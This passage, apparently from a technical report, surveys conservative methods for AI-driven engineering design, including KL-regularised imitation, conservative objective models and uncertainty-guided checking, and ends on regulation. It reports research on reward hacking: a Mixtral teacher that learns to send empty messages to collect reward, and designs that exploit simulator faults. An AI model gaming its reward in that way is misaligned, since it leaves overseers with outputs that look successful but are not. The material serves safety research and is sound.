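The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The agent's collection must contain the true theory of the world and a correct description of the mentor, and it must be rich enough to recognise the event in question. The general version also needs far too much computation to be practical. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its safety, but they did not test one.

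For structures, the assumption about the mentor may matter most. The theorem limits what the agent does by itself, but not what the mentor does when the agent asks. The designers of Tacoma Narrows followed accepted practice, so a mentor trained in that practice might well have approved the same deck. The theorem would protect against strange new failures introduced by an AI, but not against failures that human engineers would have introduced anyway.

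### Staying close to an imitation of people

AI developers already use a form of conservatism with smaller drawbacks. They train a language model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. A similar approach could keep an AI designer close to a model trained on past engineering designs.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why keeping an AI close to its original model during reinforcement learning can fail. The original model only imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out behaviour that no person would choose, so it gives that behaviour a small probability. Reinforcement learning can then find that behaviour and make it common.

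Suppose an AI model trained on proven designs also produces, once in 1,000 attempts, a design that no engineer would make and that scores very high by exploiting a fault in the simulator. If a quantilizer keeps the best-scoring 1% of the model's designs, these flawed designs make up a tenth of its choices, and if it keeps the best 0.1%, they make up all of them. The mathematical bound still holds, but it is relative to the model's failure rate, which may be far higher than that of the real engineers.

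Cohen and colleagues measure distance from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A KL limit of 10 units lets a system always do something the original model would do only once in about 22,000 tries. A quantilizer that keeps the best 1% is 4.6 units from the original model.

They prove that, after a simple event the imitator has never seen, an idealised agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximising plan with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The size of that divergence does not depend on how safely the people being imitated behave. More training data helps very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. In engineering, such an event could be the first bridge beyond a certain span.

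The researchers then tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 units, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward each time. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because silence was easy to continue once it had begun.

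GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared the transcripts and judged the trained teacher better than the original in only 11% of pairs with a budget of 20 and 15% with a budget of 10. Making the conversations longer while keeping the total budget fixed did not weaken the effect. This suggests that a design system that makes many decisions can produce a very unusual design even if its average departure per decision is small.

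The experiment supports the claim that a learned imitation can constrain an AI only weakly. It does not show an AI exploiting that weakness to cause a disaster, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems of the time were not capable enough to show exactly the failure they predict. Their theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody could build.

They propose a pessimistic imitator, which takes several plausible models of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model of an engineering team gives a 3% chance that the team would choose a certain joint and another gives zero, the imitator gives the joint zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

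If the true description of the team is among the plausible models, an AI kept close to this imitator is at least as close to the real team. But the researchers had no practical way to build the imitator, and it would sometimes stop and wait for a person. They also acknowledge that their approach offers "no roadmap to A+ performance", because ruling out very unusual behaviour also rules out some excellent ideas.

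### Marking down unfamiliar designs

Machine-learning researchers have tested a simpler kind of conservatism on practical design tasks. In these tasks, a neural network learns from past designs and their measured results to predict performance. A search algorithm then looks for a design with higher predicted performance, without new experiments. It often finds one that is unlike the past designs and whose performance the network badly overestimates.

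Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network to give such designs lower scores. During training, they repeatedly start from a known design and change it in small steps that raise its predicted performance. They then adjust the network to minimise

½ × (average squared error on known designs) + α × (average prediction for the changed designs − average prediction for known designs)

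The first term keeps predictions accurate where there are data, and the second lowers the scores of designs that a search is likely to reach. The number α sets how conservative the model is. If α is too small, the model still overrates bad designs, and if it is too large, the search cannot move away from known designs. Trabucco and colleagues have the program adjust α to limit the gap between the two average predictions.

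Under certain assumptions, the model provably does not overestimate, on average, the designs the search finds, though it may still overrate an individual design. One assumption is that true performance never changes too abruptly between similar designs, which may not hold where a small change introduces a new way to fail.

The researchers compared the conservative model with nine other methods on seven tasks, including designing superconducting materials, DNA sequences and simulated robots. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers scored the best one. The conservative model averaged 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, and was among the best on four of the seven tasks.

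But someone building a single platform cannot test 128 and keep the winner, so the median proposal is a better guide. By that measure the conservative model's average was 0.590, and the next best method scored 0.574. The table compares its median proposals on six tasks with those from an ordinary search that had no conservative term:

| Task | Best design in the data | Ordinary search | Conservative model |
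|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| Genetic sequence for protein production | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Body of the "Ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of the "D'Kitty" robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for the "Hopper" robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

On the first two tasks, the conservative search performed almost a fifth worse than the ordinary search. On the robot tasks, the ordinary search performed very badly, and conservatism recovered much of the loss. Even with conservatism, the typical Hopper controller was much worse than one already in the data, so a cautious designer would have done better to keep the old controller.

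How much a designer loses by being conservative depends on how accurate the original predictions are, which the designer may not know without new tests. *Design-Bench* (2022), a standard set of design tasks, reports that simple methods did comparatively well and concludes that the field needs more careful tuning.

Much later research has kept some form of conservatism, according to *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026). *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao and Nguyen, 2025) adds a penalty for "sharp" models, whose behaviour changes a lot when they are slightly disturbed. The paper reports improvements of up to 9.6%, and the penalty works with different kinds of model. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) describes alternatives that learn to rank designs,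 or that generate promising designs directly instead of scoring them first.

*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) proposes approving a design only if a cautious lower estimate of its performance exceeds the target. This estimate resembles the conservative material strengths that aircraft engineers use. The paper's artificial test has two groups of unfamiliar designs, both of which the model rates highly. The true score is about 1.7 at the centre of the first group and about 0.4 at the centre of the second. Rejecting both groups would be safe, but a useful rule has to approve designs from the first and reject those from the second.

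These benchmarks measure performance, not how often a finished product fails. A conservative estimate of a robot's speed does not protect against its leg breaking from fatigue. To use these methods for safety, engineers would have to have the model also predict strength, fatigue life and other limits, which again requires somebody to list them.

### Using doubt to decide what to check

A system can also respond to an uncertain prediction by checking it. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), Xue, Ooi and colleagues tried this on patterned metal surfaces that block some radio frequencies and let others through. Even a symmetrical pattern on an 18-by-18 grid has about 35 trillion possible designs. The researchers spent around two months simulating 10,000 of them to train and test a neural network.

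The network predicts how much of a radio wave each surface transmits and reflects. Physics requires the transmitted wave to equal the incoming wave plus the reflected one, accounting for the reflected wave's sign. If the network's predictions break this rule, at least one of them must be wrong. Xue and colleagues use the size of the violation as an estimate of uncertainty that takes little compute. This estimate correlated moderately to strongly with the network's actual errors, at 0.53 to 0.75.

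They searched for designs with particle swarm optimisation, the method that sized the wind platform's tubes. A search succeeded if a detailed simulation confirmed that its final design was close to the target. In 100 runs for each of two targets, the results were:

| Search method | Success at blocking a band | Success at passing a band | Time per run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only, all candidates drawn to the best prediction | 10% | 0% | 35 |
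| Network only, each candidate drawn to its own best prediction | 28% | 99% | 36 |
| Drawn to physics violations, no detailed checks during the search | 23% | 96% | 108 |
| Physics violations, with one detailed check per round | 45% | 100% | 158 |
| Disagreement among ten networks, with one detailed check per round | 52% | 100% | 444 |
| Detailed simulation of every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 |

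This method sometimes sends the search towards unfamiliar designs instead of marking them down. Used alone, the method did not help on the harder target, where success was 23%, compared with 28% for the better network-only search. Success rose to 45% when the system also checked one design per round and used the result to guide the search. Xue and colleagues did not test the checks without the uncertainty measure, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

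The method still missed many designs that a full simulation would have found, but it took about a ninth of the time. That trade-off seems better than a fixed penalty on novelty when a reliable check is available. But the check here was another simulation, which could not reveal a flaw that both models shared. For a floating platform, the equivalent of the detailed simulation might be a wave-basin test, which is far more expensive than 24 minutes of computing.

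### What regulators ask of AI-generated designs

As of December 2026, no regulator or code body appears to require a larger safety factor because an AI produced a design, though a thorough search of draft rules and classification societies' guidance might find such a requirement. The rules for buildings, spacecraft and ships described earlier base the required evidence on the design and its intended use. The wind platform, for example, received the kind of approval in principle that a design by a human can receive.

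There are good reasons to apply the same safety factor to human and AI designers. A beam is no weaker because a computer chose its size, and engineers have used optimisation software for decades. It would also be hard to decide how much AI assistance should trigger the larger factor, and a company could avoid the rule by having an engineer redraw the AI's design.

But an AI can search more designs and trim them closer to their limits, which can change the conditions under which the existing safety factors worked. A regulator could ask any applicant, including a human team using an ordinary optimiser, how many candidates the search compared, how close the design is to each limit and which features fall outside past experience.

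AI can also write the documents that regulators use to judge a design. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a coherent safety case, the written argument that a system is safe, may no longer show that anyone understands the system. They propose that the person approving it should show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what the system will do, challenge the evidence and revise the conclusion. Their work concerns decisions to deploy advanced AI, but they consider the problem relevant to any safety-critical system. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI to write its product code. They were able to devise suitable tests of understanding, but have not yet given them to real decision-makers.
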